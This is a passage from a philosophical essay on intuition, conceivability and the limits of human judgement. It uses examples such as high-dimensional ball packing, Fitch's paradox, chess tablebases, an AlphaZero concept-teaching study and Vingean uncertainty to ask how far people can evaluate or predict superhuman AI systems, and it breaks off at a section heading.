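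In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Poincaré suggested that someone who devoted a lifetime to the fourth dimension might come to represent it. People can train some kinds of intuition. D'Alessandro and Stevens, in *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, define mature intuition as a capacity for fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference. One of their examples is the mathematician William Thurston, who spent several years building an intuition for certain curved three-dimensional spaces and then made a famous conjecture about all spaces in a broader class. Someone with this sort of intuition may sense what comes next without being able to picture it. A child's feeling of certainty that multiplying always makes a number bigger is also an intuition, but it is too unreliable to count as mature.

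Kant believed that geometric proofs needed intuition. *Geometry and Spatial Intuition* (Jagnow, 2002) describes how David Hilbert undercut this view in 1899 by deriving geometry from formal axioms alone. Jagnow still defends a role for intuition in Euclid's geometry, which he takes to describe the space we see. His position is compatible with mathematicians reasoning about spaces that nobody sees.

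The logician Gottlob Frege held in his early work that an axiom of geometry could be denied without contradiction. In 1884 he wrote that we can assume a four-dimensional space in conceptual thought, though we cannot intuit one. Later he compared a false axiom to a square circle. Tappenden (2000), in *Frege on Axioms, Indirect Proof, and Independence Arguments in Geometry*, explains that Frege took an axiom to be a true thought, so it made no sense to suppose it false. If someone rejected Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, Frege assumed that they meant something else by "straight line" or "parallel". Whether a description contains a contradiction can therefore depend on how one reads its words. "An aligned AI system that harms its users" is a contradiction if "aligned" means harmless, but not if it means obedient to the developer.

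### Finding no contradiction, imagining and being possible

Someone can fail to find a contradiction in an idea just by not looking very hard. In "Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?" (1993), Stephen Yablo therefore counts people as conceiving of something only if they imagine a situation that they take to make it true. His test case is Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Imagining a computer that announces a counterexample is not enough, because the computer could be wrong. To imagine the conjecture being false, someone would have to imagine a particular even number and see that no two primes add up to it. Yablo reports that no thought experiment he can perform makes the conjecture seem either possible or impossible to him.

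David Chalmers gives names to the two standards in "Does Conceivability Entail Possibility?" (2002). A claim is *negatively conceivable* if one cannot rule it out by reasoning alone, and *positively conceivable* if one can imagine a situation in which it is true. For Chalmers, imagining a situation doesn't require picturing it, since one can imagine an invisible being. He also distinguishes what a person finds conceivable at first from what an ideal reasoner would still find conceivable after unlimited reflection. "Conceivable" as used here is close to his negative kind, as judged by an ordinary person. "Intuitable" requires a more direct grasp than his positive kind does.

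The Jacobian conjecture shows that something can seem conceivable to ordinary people and still be impossible. For 87 years, mathematicians could suppose that the conjecture was true in three dimensions without detecting a contradiction. Alpöge's map then showed that it was false, and since mathematical facts could not have been otherwise, it could never have been true. An ideal reasoner would have found such a map at once, but nobody is an ideal reasoner. Chalmers argues that conceivability leads to some kind of possibility only for ideal reasoners.

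### A ball that sticks out of its box

A problem about packing balls shows how much people can establish without intuition. Four circles of radius 1, centred at the points (±1, ±1), fit inside a square with sides of length 4. Each circle touches two sides of the square and two other circles. A smaller circle fits into the gap in the middle and touches all four. In three dimensions, eight balls of radius 1 fit into a cubic box in the same way, with a smaller ball between them.

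In *n* dimensions, a point is a list of *n* numbers, and Pythagoras's theorem gives its distance from the centre of the box:

$$d=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2+\cdots+x_n^2}$$

The box consists of all points whose coordinates lie between −2 and 2. It holds 2ⁿ unit balls, centred at (±1, ..., ±1). Each of these centres lies at distance √*n* from the middle, because the sum under the root is 1 + 1 + ... + 1. The surface of a unit ball comes 1 closer than its centre. A ball in the middle that just touches all the others therefore has the radius

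$$r=\sqrt{n}-1$$

The walls are always 2 away from the middle, however many dimensions there are.

| Dimensions | Unit balls | Radius of the middle ball | Distance to each wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 512 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.16 | 2 |

In four dimensions, the middle ball is as large as the others. In nine it reaches the walls, and in ten it sticks out through them, although the unit balls surrounding it are all still inside the box.

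A sceptic can check this in ten dimensions with a single point, whose first coordinate is 2.1 and whose other coordinates are all 0. The point is 2.1 from the middle, so it lies inside the middle ball. Its first coordinate is greater than 2, so it also lies outside the box. The nearest centres of unit balls are √(1.1² + 9) away, or about 3.2, so the point is well outside those balls too.

A partial explanation is that in *n* dimensions the corners of the box are 2√*n* from the middle, which is 2.8 in two dimensions and 6.3 in ten. The unit balls move outwards with the corners and leave more and more room near the centre of each wall. From 1,206 dimensions on, the middle ball has a greater volume than the box. Even with this explanation, anyone who tries to picture the middle ball will probably wrongly imagine it with spikes.

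People who follow this derivation do see the notation. Walker, in *What Frege's Platonism Cannot Be*, quotes Frege's 1882 remark that a concept cannot itself be intuited and needs an intuitable sign to appear to us. The formula √*n* − 1 is such a sign, and it is short enough to take in at a glance. If the formula had filled a thousand pages, people could still have checked each line, but few would have known what to expect from it.

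### Four combinations

Conceivable things need not be intuitable, and it is worth asking whether the reverse can happen too:

| | Intuitable | Not intuitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Conceivable** | A triangle | The ball in ten dimensions |
| **Not conceivable** | The Penrose triangle, if an illusion of grasping it counts | The largest prime number |

Chess endgames are another example for the top right of the table. Databases list the best moves for every position with only a few pieces left, and some of the forced wins take fifty moves or more. The writer Gwern regards these wins as inscrutable, because the only explanation for a move is the whole tree of possible continuations. People can still describe the position, state the rules and follow the win to its end.

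The largest prime number is easy to mention, but Euclid showed that the description contradicts itself. If you multiply all the primes up to the supposed largest and add 1, none of those primes divides the result, so it must have a larger prime factor. Behaviour that no human could describe would also belong in this part of the table, at least for humans. Nobody can give an example, and whether any exists depends on the permanent limits of understanding.

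The bottom left cell of the table is the hardest to fill. In 1958, Lionel and Roger Penrose published a drawing that seems to show a solid triangle made of three straight beams, each at a right angle to the next. Its angles would add up to 270 degrees, but the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180. People recognise the drawing at once and feel that they see an object. If grasping something requires grasping it correctly, the cell is empty, because nobody can correctly recognise an instance of something that has no instances.

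Frege himself had an illusion of this kind. He built his account of arithmetic on the apparently obvious idea that for every condition there is a collection of the things that meet it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell asked him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. This collection would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, which is a contradiction.

### Two bad inferences

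A claim can be meaningful and testable even if we cannot imagine what it describes. The claim that the ball stays inside the box in ten dimensions is meaningful, and it is false. Claims about the physical world can work the same way. Helmholtz explains that astronomers could test whether space is pseudospherical by measuring how much stars appear to shift as the Earth moves around the Sun. In flat space this shift approaches zero for very distant stars, while in pseudospherical space some of it would remain at any distance. Astronomers could make these measurements without picturing a curved space, although the measurements of Helmholtz's time could not distinguish the remaining shift from zero.

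Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity describes gravity using a curved four-dimensional space-time, which is at least as hard to picture. The theory predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the amount calculated from Newton's theory. British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919, and their results favoured Einstein. They had to measure the positions of dots on photographic plates, which anyone with the right instrument could do.

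When people cannot imagine a result, they lose the intuition that often catches mistakes. A vet who calculates that a cat weighs 400 kilograms will look for the error. Someone who mistakenly derived √*n* + 1 for the radius of the middle ball would notice nothing odd in ten dimensions, but in two dimensions the formula gives a radius of 2.4, which the drawing shows is far too big.

Being able to conceive of something also does not prove that it is possible. Descartes believed that God could bring about whatever he himself clearly and distinctly conceived. Since he could conceive of his mind without his body, he concluded that it could exist without one. Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who read the *Meditations* before publication, objected with a triangle. Someone may know for certain that a triangle is right-angled and still doubt whether the square on its longest side equals the sum of the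 squares on the other two sides. By Descartes's reasoning, God could make a right-angled triangle without this property. Descartes denied that the cases were alike, but Arnauld's example shows that people can separate two things in thought because they have overlooked the connection between them.

Inferring that something is likely requires even more. An AI system that can persuade any person of anything with a single sentence seems to involve no contradiction. But whether such sentences exist depends on how people's minds work, so a forecaster who thinks such a system is likely needs evidence about people's minds. Similarly, being able to conceive of a ball in ten dimensions is little evidence about how many dimensions space has.

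### Reasoning about a superintelligence

Writers on AI often argue that we should not expect to predict what a superintelligence will do, just as chimpanzees cannot predict what we will do. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a 2015 farewell post on that forum, calls this argument nonsense. Its author believes that humans can reason about anything through mathematical models, and that no part of nature has stayed beyond our understanding once we had enough evidence. Physicists have no intuition for the eleven-dimensional space of string theory, but they can work out what follows from it. Similarly, the author argues, we may be able to reason in advance about a superintelligence's behaviour even if we have no intuition for how it thinks.

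The ball in the box supports part of this argument, since people derived its radius without any intuition for ten dimensions. But they started from a complete description of the box and the balls, and string theorists likewise have equations. "A system that is much better than humans at achieving its goals" is a description without equations, and we can derive very little from it about what the system will do on a given day.

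Developers have an exact description of each AI system they build, which consists of the billions of numbers they adjust during training. Together with an input, these numbers determine how probable each output is. But nobody has a short formula for deriving the behaviour from the numbers, so developers mostly have to run the system to see what it does rather than reason about it in advance.

The claim that nothing in nature has stayed beyond our understanding is also hard to refute, because one can always attribute a failure to a lack of evidence. The comparison with physicists is an analogy, although the post's main complaint is that philosophers reason by analogy. Physicists have not yet found experimental evidence for the extra dimensions, so their work shows that people can derive the consequences of such a theory, but not that the theory is true.

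A reader replied that the danger lay in how long understanding would take. A person can imagine five or six balls moving at once, but would have to trace the paths of a hundred balls one at a time. The author answered that physicists do not take prohibitively long to understand quantum mechanics. That is true, but AI companies replace their systems every few months, while quantum mechanics does not change as students learn it.

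Another dispute in the comments on *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* was about thought experiments. The author argued that thought experiments can show people they are confused, but are not evidence and should not change anyone's beliefs. The author said Einstein's thought experiments introduced relativity beautifully, but real experiments proved him right. A commenter objected that before people can pick out a hypothesis as worth testing, they must have come to think it more likely.

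The commenter has a point about people who have not yet thought of every hypothesis. The regulator who counted surviving patients should become less confident in the AI system once it occurs to him that the volunteers may have been healthier, even though he has no new data. Thinking of a rival explanation can rightly change his beliefs without telling him which explanation is correct.

### Music that sounds like static

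Manheim has proposed a thought experiment about work that humans can neither intuit nor judge. In it, a superintelligence writes music that has brilliant structure but sounds like static to us. Human listeners might be unable to tell whether the music was brilliant or meaningless. Manheim was unsure whether genius at that level is a coherent idea.

Gwern replied that people could find out whether the static had structure by letting other AI systems or ordinary algorithms try to predict or compress it. Suppose the recording consists of a million zeros and ones, and another system guesses each digit before it comes. If the digits were random, the system would get about 500,000 right, and rarely more than 1,500 above or below that. If it gets 510,000 right, chance is no longer a serious explanation, even though the pattern is too slight for any listener to notice.

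Compression tests the same thing, because a system that can predict the next digit can also store the recording in less space. In this example, it would save about 290 digits. Random recordings almost never allow that, because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but far fewer strings short enough to save that much space. No compression method can shorten even one in 2⁹⁹ of the original strings by 100 digits or more. People have to choose the method before they receive the recording, since otherwise someone could hide the whole recording inside the program that unpacks it.

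Failing to compress the static proves much less than succeeding. Ordinary compression programs cannot shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program can generate them. A well-encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. No general procedure can find the shortest description of every string, so people can discover structure in the static but can rarely rule it out.

Structure is also no evidence of merit. A refrigerator's hum compresses extremely well, and a railway timetable turned into sound would still have plenty of structure. The test can also mislead if the second system is a copy of the composer, because the copy might predict the piece perfectly when both use the same procedure for generating meaningless noise.

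Gwern compared the static with the features of images that image classifiers use but people cannot see. When researchers erase these features, the classifiers do worse. This shows more than structure, because the pictures have correct labels that the features help to predict. Music has no correct label, so erasing parts of the static and checking whether other systems still chose to listen to it would show only what those systems like, and they might have bad taste.

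Whether the piece has merit also depends on whom it is for. If the music is for humans and every human hears static, it is bad music, and people can judge that. They are unable to judge its merit only if it is for some other audience. Manheim similarly argues that a city designed by a superintelligence would be a failure if its residents could not find their way around it, however intricate the plan.

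Manheim conceded that the music was not a great example, since humans can also make puzzles that nobody can solve. He was more concerned about whether important problems have solutions that only a superintelligence could understand. One of his examples is a treatment that reverses ageing but might cause harm many years later. A compression test would not help there, because everyone would already accept that the treatment had structure. Patients would want to know whether it was safe, and doctors who could not follow the reasoning behind it might need decades of trials to find out.

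## Whether anything lies beyond human judgement in principle

The fifth grade of reach covers behaviour that no human will ever judge. Some behaviour belongs there only by accident. Suppose an AI system labels 1,000 tissue samples as cancerous or healthy, and a fire destroys the samples before anyone examines them. Nobody will ever know whether a given label was right, although a pathologist could have checked it in minutes the day before the fire. It is harder to say whether any behaviour would have been beyond human judgement even if nothing had gone wrong.

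### Questions that need a bigger budget

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which concerns programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a limited number of steps. The limit may grow with the length of the question. For any reasonable limit, there is a class of questions that no program can always answer correctly within that limit, but some program can with a somewhat larger one.

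The proof constructs a question based on the evaluator. For each program with text of length *n*, the question is whether the program, given its own text as input, answers yes within a limit of *n*³ steps.

1. Suppose a program E answers this question correctly for every program and always finishes at least one step before the limit.
2. Write a program N that runs E on whatever text it receives and then gives the opposite answer. Reversing the answer takes one step, so N also finishes within the limit.
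3. Give N its own text. N runs E, which has to determine whether N will answer yes.
4. If E answers yes, N answers no, so E was wrong. If E answers no, N answers yes within the limit, so E was wrong again.

No such E can exist. With a larger budget, a program can answer the question by running the other program and counting its steps. This takes more than *n*³ steps, because the simulator also has to look up each instruction and keep the count. In 1966, F. C. Hennie and Stearns found a simulation that increases the budget needed only by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the original budget. For a budget of a billion steps, that logarithm is about 30.

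The theorem concerns worst cases. E has to be wrong about N, but it might be right about every other program anyone ever writes. Its designers could even add the correct answer for N, though the improved evaluator would then have an N of its own. No single question makes every evaluator fail, because either a program that always answers yes or one that always answers no will be right. The theorem therefore doesn't give an example of behaviour that nobody can judge.

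In 1984, Fred Cohen used a similar argument about computer viruses. He described a program that contains a copy of the software that will inspect it. The program runs this copy on itself and spreads only if the verdict is "safe", so either verdict is wrong. The inspectors could reject every program in which they find a copy of their software, though this would cause some false alarms. The example still shows that a fixed inspection procedure is risky when the people under inspection know it in full.

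The theorem has to be applied to people with care, because they learn, consult each other and use computers, so a single fixed program describes them poorly. But their time is limited. Someone who carries out one step per second for 16 hours a day will complete about 1.7 billion steps in 80 years, which is too few to read a text of two billion symbols. We don't need a theorem to find that limit. The theorem shows that evaluators still face limits when they get more time for longer questions. It applies to evaluators who work alone, and someone with a helper's argument to check may need far less time.

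Some limits remain however large the budget is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Consider a program that checks every proof from the standard axioms of set theory and stops if it finds a contradiction. Most mathematicians expect it to run forever. If they are right, a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms. But people can still judge that the program will run forever for other reasons, such as the fact that nobody has found a contradiction in a century of use. They could also prove it from stronger axioms if they trusted those.

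### A truth that nobody can know

Logic also shows that some truths are unknowable, whatever resources people have. Frederic Fitch published the argument for this in 1963. He had received it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, later identified as the logician Alonzo Church, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002).

Let *Kp* mean that someone, at some time, knows that *p*. The argument concerns sentences of the form "*p* is true, and nobody ever knows that *p*". It starts by supposing that somebody does know such a sentence:

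| Line | In symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Somebody knows the whole sentence (assumption) |
| 2 | Kp ∧ K¬Kp | Whoever knows that two things are true knows each of them |
| 3 | Kp ∧ ¬Kp | Whatever people know is true, so the second half of line 2 gives ¬Kp |
| 4 | ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Line 3 is a contradiction, so the assumption is false |
| 5 | ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | The argument used no facts about the world, so the assumption could not possibly (◇) be true |

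The sentence can still be true. If the label on sample 417 was right, then "The label was right, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true, and nobody can know it. If the label was wrong, the same goes for "The label was wrong, and nobody ever knows that it was." One of these two sentences is therefore an unknowable truth, so we can know that such truths exist, even though we can't say which sentence is one.

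The same argument applies to evaluation. Nobody can establish both that a particular output was right and that nobody will ever establish this, but people can know that such outputs exist. If the system had labelled 95% of very similar samples correctly, about 950 of the 1,000 labels were probably right, though nobody will ever be able to tell which ones.

Proof that the label was wrong would refute the first half of the sentence "The label was right, and nobody ever knows that it was", and proof that the label was right would refute the second half. The sentence is therefore falsifiable in Popper's sense, although nobody could verify it. This is awkward for philosophers such as Schlick, who held that meaningful claims must be verifiable in principle. Fitch's argument attracted wide attention only after W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered it in 1976, and many philosophers then took it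 to refute verificationism.

In 1982, Timothy Williamson pointed out that someone who thinks all truths are knowable could respond by giving up the rule of classical logic that lets us infer that something is true because it is not false. They would then have to accept that no truth is unknown, but not that every truth is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they would still have to accept that if nobody ever knows something, it is false. Nobody will ever know that sample 417 was cancerous, so it was not. But nobody will ever know that it was not cancerous either, so that is also false, which is a contradiction. They can avoid it only by denying that any particular question stays undecided forever, and that is hard to believe about sample 417 after the fire.

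Fitch's argument has no bearing on how difficult it is to judge an output. If the pathologist had examined sample 417 before the fire, as she could have, she would have found out whether the label was right, and the sentence claiming that nobody ever knows would have been false. The sentence is unknowable because of its second half, the claim that nobody ever knows, and the argument works just as well if the first half is about something as simple as the number of coins in a jar.

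### Limits built into the mind

McGinn later argued for a more substantial limit. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he called a mind *cognitively closed* to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) lists his examples as the mind–body problem, the self and free will. McGinn thinks these problems have ordinary scientific answers that humans cannot find.

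McGinn's argument about consciousness starts from the two ways we learn about it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not our brains, and the senses show us brains only as objects in space. He thinks that neither can reveal the property that connects brains to experiences. He also thinks that we could not infer this property from observations of the brain, because explaining those observations would only require more physical properties. But physicists have formed the concept of a quantum state, which resembles nothing that anyone perceives, so it isn't obvious that the concepts available to brain scientists are so limited.

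Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that there are probably thoughts a given mind cannot have, because every mind has some innate structure that makes certain hypotheses easier to think of than others. Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which humans can solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. A rat can learn to run many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn right at every prime-numbered fork. Chomsky expects humans to have comparable limits, because the endowment that makes some things easy for us to learn makes others hard or impossible. These arguments make it plausible that limits exist, but they don't establish where they are.

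Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey can neither understand nor answer questions about electrons, whereas people understand questions about free will at least well enough to argue about them. Dennett adds that, by Fodor's and Chomsky's own account of language, people can in principle understand any grammatical sentence, including any that could state the best answers.

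This is a good reply to McGinn's list, which contains only questions that people ask. But understanding a question does not guarantee that we can answer it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess understands the question of whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer. A billion-word sentence can also be grammatical, but no reader could keep track of it. Dennett also cannot rule out questions that humans are unable to ask, although nobody could give an example of one.

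Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn uses "understanding" in two senses. A mind is psychologically closed to an answer it cannot grasp, and representationally closed to one it cannot represent at all. McGinn infers the second from the first, but people might be able to write down a correct answer that none of them can grasp, much as they can calculate with dimensions they cannot picture. Quantum mechanics may be such a case. Physicists use it to predict the electron's magnetism correctly to more than ten digits, but they still disagree about what the theory implies about the world.

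Evaluating an answer often requires only being able to represent it. A regulator who wants to know whether a bridge design will hold needs to calculate the loads correctly, but does not need a feeling for why the design works. People can also represent far more on paper and in computers than in their heads. Vlerick argued in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014) that biological limits on our minds do not show that any answers are closed to us.

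### Universal explainers with finite time

The physicist David Deutsch rejects such limits. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be understood. He argues by analogy with general-purpose computers, each of which can run any program that any other can, given enough time and memory. If another being's thinking is a computation, people could carry out the same computation. The other being's only advantages would be speed and memory, and people can build machines to get more of both. In his view, claiming that some things can be explained but never understood by humans is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

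Most of the difficulty lies in the condition "given enough time and memory". A language model that uses all of its trillion parameters needs about two trillion arithmetic operations to produce each word or part of a word. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would take about 63,000 years to do the same. The time hierarchy theorem shows that time limits can matter even between two computers of the same kind, because some questions can be answered only with more steps, however cleverly the computer is programmed.

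Deutsch can answer that people should let machines do the operations. That extends what people can compute, but it doesn't show that they understand the result. Someone who followed the model's calculations for 63,000 years might understand each multiplication and still have no idea why the model produced the word. Deutsch would say that a good explanation is much shorter than the calculation. That is often true in physics, where a few equations describe many events, but the analogy with computers gives no reason to expect it everywhere.

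In *Acentric Intelligence*, a paper she wrote for her own education, Aliman takes the more extreme position that no civilisation can reliably build anything superintelligent compared with itself. Her proposed test has willing people from the whole civilisation judge whether a system can repeatedly create better scientific explanations, and do so faster than humans. The test sensibly compares the system with humanity as a whole rather than with one expert. But a system would also fail if its explanations were too hard for all those people, so a failure would not show whether the explanations were bad or beyond them.

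### Perfect chess without a reason

Chess endgame databases, known as tablebases, are a useful test of these views because they contain perfect play that nobody can explain in the usual way. To build one, a program starts from every possible checkmate with a given set of pieces and works backwards. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. When the program can't mark any more positions, the rest are draws.

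Researchers in Moscow completed the tablebases for seven pieces, including the kings, in 2012. In the longest win they found, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. There are about 424 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, so a person who looked at one per second would need about 13 million years to see them all. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of a shorter record win that a grandmaster would be no better at such endgames than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

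Tablebases have also corrected human judgement. From 1851, chess books treated one defensive setup with a knight against two bishops as a draw. In 1983, a database by the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that the bishops win. Players can learn from tablebases too. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook in 50 moves while Thompson's database played the defence. He failed, studied the endgame for a couple of weeks, and then won the rook on the 50th move. Perfect play from his starting position would have taken 31 moves.

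Despite their size, tablebases belong in grade 3 rather than grade 5, because people can use software to check any entry against the entries one move later. If the tablebase lists a forced mate in 20 moves, there must be a move after which every reply allows a mate in 19 or fewer. But people lack an explanation of the moves that they could apply to other positions.

The claim that perfect play has no short explanation is ambiguous. The rules of chess and the method of working backwards are a short explanation in one sense, since they fit on a few pages and together determine every entry, but applying them takes an enormous amount of computation. A player wants a rule that is both short and quick to use. Nobody has proved that no such rule exists for the hard seven-piece endgames, and Browne's second attempt suggests that some endgames can at least be partly learned.

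In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on boards of *n* by *n* squares, with more pieces as the board grows. Using the time hierarchy theorem, they proved that the time needed to work out perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case, so no quick rule gives perfect play on boards of every size. The result doesn't settle anything about the ordinary board, which has finitely many positions, so a big enough table could list the best move in each.

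Nobody is likely to build that table. There are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, and a machine that processed a billion billion of them per second would take about a billion times the age of the universe. If a chess engine opens by moving its king's pawn, humans may never know whether that move is a mistake against perfect play. But chess may have a shortcut, as checkers did. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and they had to examine only about 10¹⁴ of its 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

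### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Tablebases come from exhaustive search, but an AI system may also play better because it has learned ideas that people lack. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many close matches between human chess concepts and patterns inside its neural network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022), so part of what AlphaZero uses is familiar. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to people (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

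The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves. To choose a move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers looked for a pattern of activity in the network that was either stronger at every step of the continuation AlphaZero preferred than in the ones it rejected, or weaker at every step. They called such a pattern a concept and favoured patterns that involved as little of the network as possible.

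Most of these concepts were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. They first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games described better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of those remaining, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original concepts would survive both steps.

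The second filter is only a rough guide to what is new to people. In one layer of the network, AlphaZero's positions produced 8,269 independent patterns and the human positions 7,857, a difference of about 5%. Grandmasters may also know an idea missing from human games but seldom find a use for it.

The four students were all current or former world champions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each student first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

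In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king's position, which later allows White to give up the queen and still come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's idea clever, had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

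| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Given those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it would have to be at least 0.32. If each concept that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

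Schut and colleagues also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions. They acknowledge that the students may only have learned to look for strange moves, but argue that players this strong do so anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, although a different move may have been just as good. The 1970 test that Manheim imagined has a similar weakness with the roles reversed, since grandmasters grade the programs. Some grandmasters in the study mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

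In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond existing human knowledge but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this for some of the concepts they tested. It is much weaker evidence about AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole, because they had discarded nearly all the concepts they found, most of which had failed the test with the other network. They also searched only for patterns with a simple mathematical form. If AlphaZero has concepts that no human could learn, this procedure would probably have missed them.

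One grandmaster did fail to learn a concept, which involved giving up material in return for more space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another afterwards, rejecting a pawn advance because the opponent could keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may need more examples, and note that the grandmasters had only a fixed amount of time to study. An experiment this short cannot distinguish a concept that no human could learn from one that would take a grandmaster a year to learn.

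## Predicting results without predicting actions

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles still missed more than half of its moves afterwards, but any of them could have predicted that AlphaZero would beat them in a match. People can often predict what a stronger player will achieve without knowing what it will do, so they can test some claims about behaviour they cannot evaluate.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, quotes his account of the editor's reply: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The difficulty was predicting the character's actions, because Vinge would have had to work out for himself what someone far more intelligent would do. He concluded that once such minds exist,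 the world will pass beyond our understanding.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the narrower claim that, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by copying its moves. This applies only to people without machine aid. A reader objected that someone could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, which is true, but it would take far too long, as it would with a language model's calculations. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of Deep Blue's search.

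Deep Blue's programmers did not know its next move either, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. The more intelligent people believe a program is, the less confident they are about its exact actions and the more confident they are about the outcome. Vinge was right that we can't predict the exact moves of minds greater than ours, but that doesn't mean we can know nothing about them.

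### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you give every legal move a probability. Your forecasts can be well calibrated even if you have no skill. If there are 20 legal moves and you assign 5% to each, moves you gave 5% will happen 5% of the time. Now suppose a second machine, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random, using the probabilities you forecast for Deep Blue.

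You have the same beliefs about where each machine will move next, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If you gave every move 5%, RandomBlue would be equally likely to play any of them. A grandmaster's forecasts would make RandomBlue play better, but still not well. If the grandmaster gave a total of 3% on each turn to moves that look like blunders, RandomBlue would have about a 70% chance of playing at least one of them over 40 moves.

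You would also react differently to a surprising move. Deep Blue chooses the move it estimates to be best, so if it plays one you thought unlikely, its search has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to do worse than you did before the move. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably just picked a bad one at random, and you should expect to win sooner.

You can have the same beliefs about every move two players will make and different beliefs about their results, even though the moves determine the results. In a simpler game, a player sees ten 30-digit numbers, one after another, and has to say whether each has an even or an odd number of prime factors. You can't factor the numbers by hand, so you give each answer 50%, whether the player is a program that factors numbers correctly or a person tossing a coin. But you expect the program to get all ten right, while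 the person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

If you could do all the arithmetic, the difference would disappear. You would give the program's correct answers 100% each, and a player who drew from that forecast would win too. The same holds for chess. The probability of a whole sequence of moves *m*₁, *m*₂, ..., *m*ₖ is

$$P(m_1,\dots,m_k)=P(m_1)\,P(m_2\mid m_1)\cdots P(m_k\mid m_1,\dots,m_{k-1})$$

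Someone who could follow every sequence to its end would know which ones Deep Blue wins, and could add up their probabilities to get its chance of winning. RandomBlue draws its moves from the same probabilities, so it must have the same chance against the same opponent. Arbital therefore says the comparison requires an observer who lacks *logical omniscience*, meaning someone who, like every human chess player, doesn't know everything that follows from what they know.

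### Testing a rating

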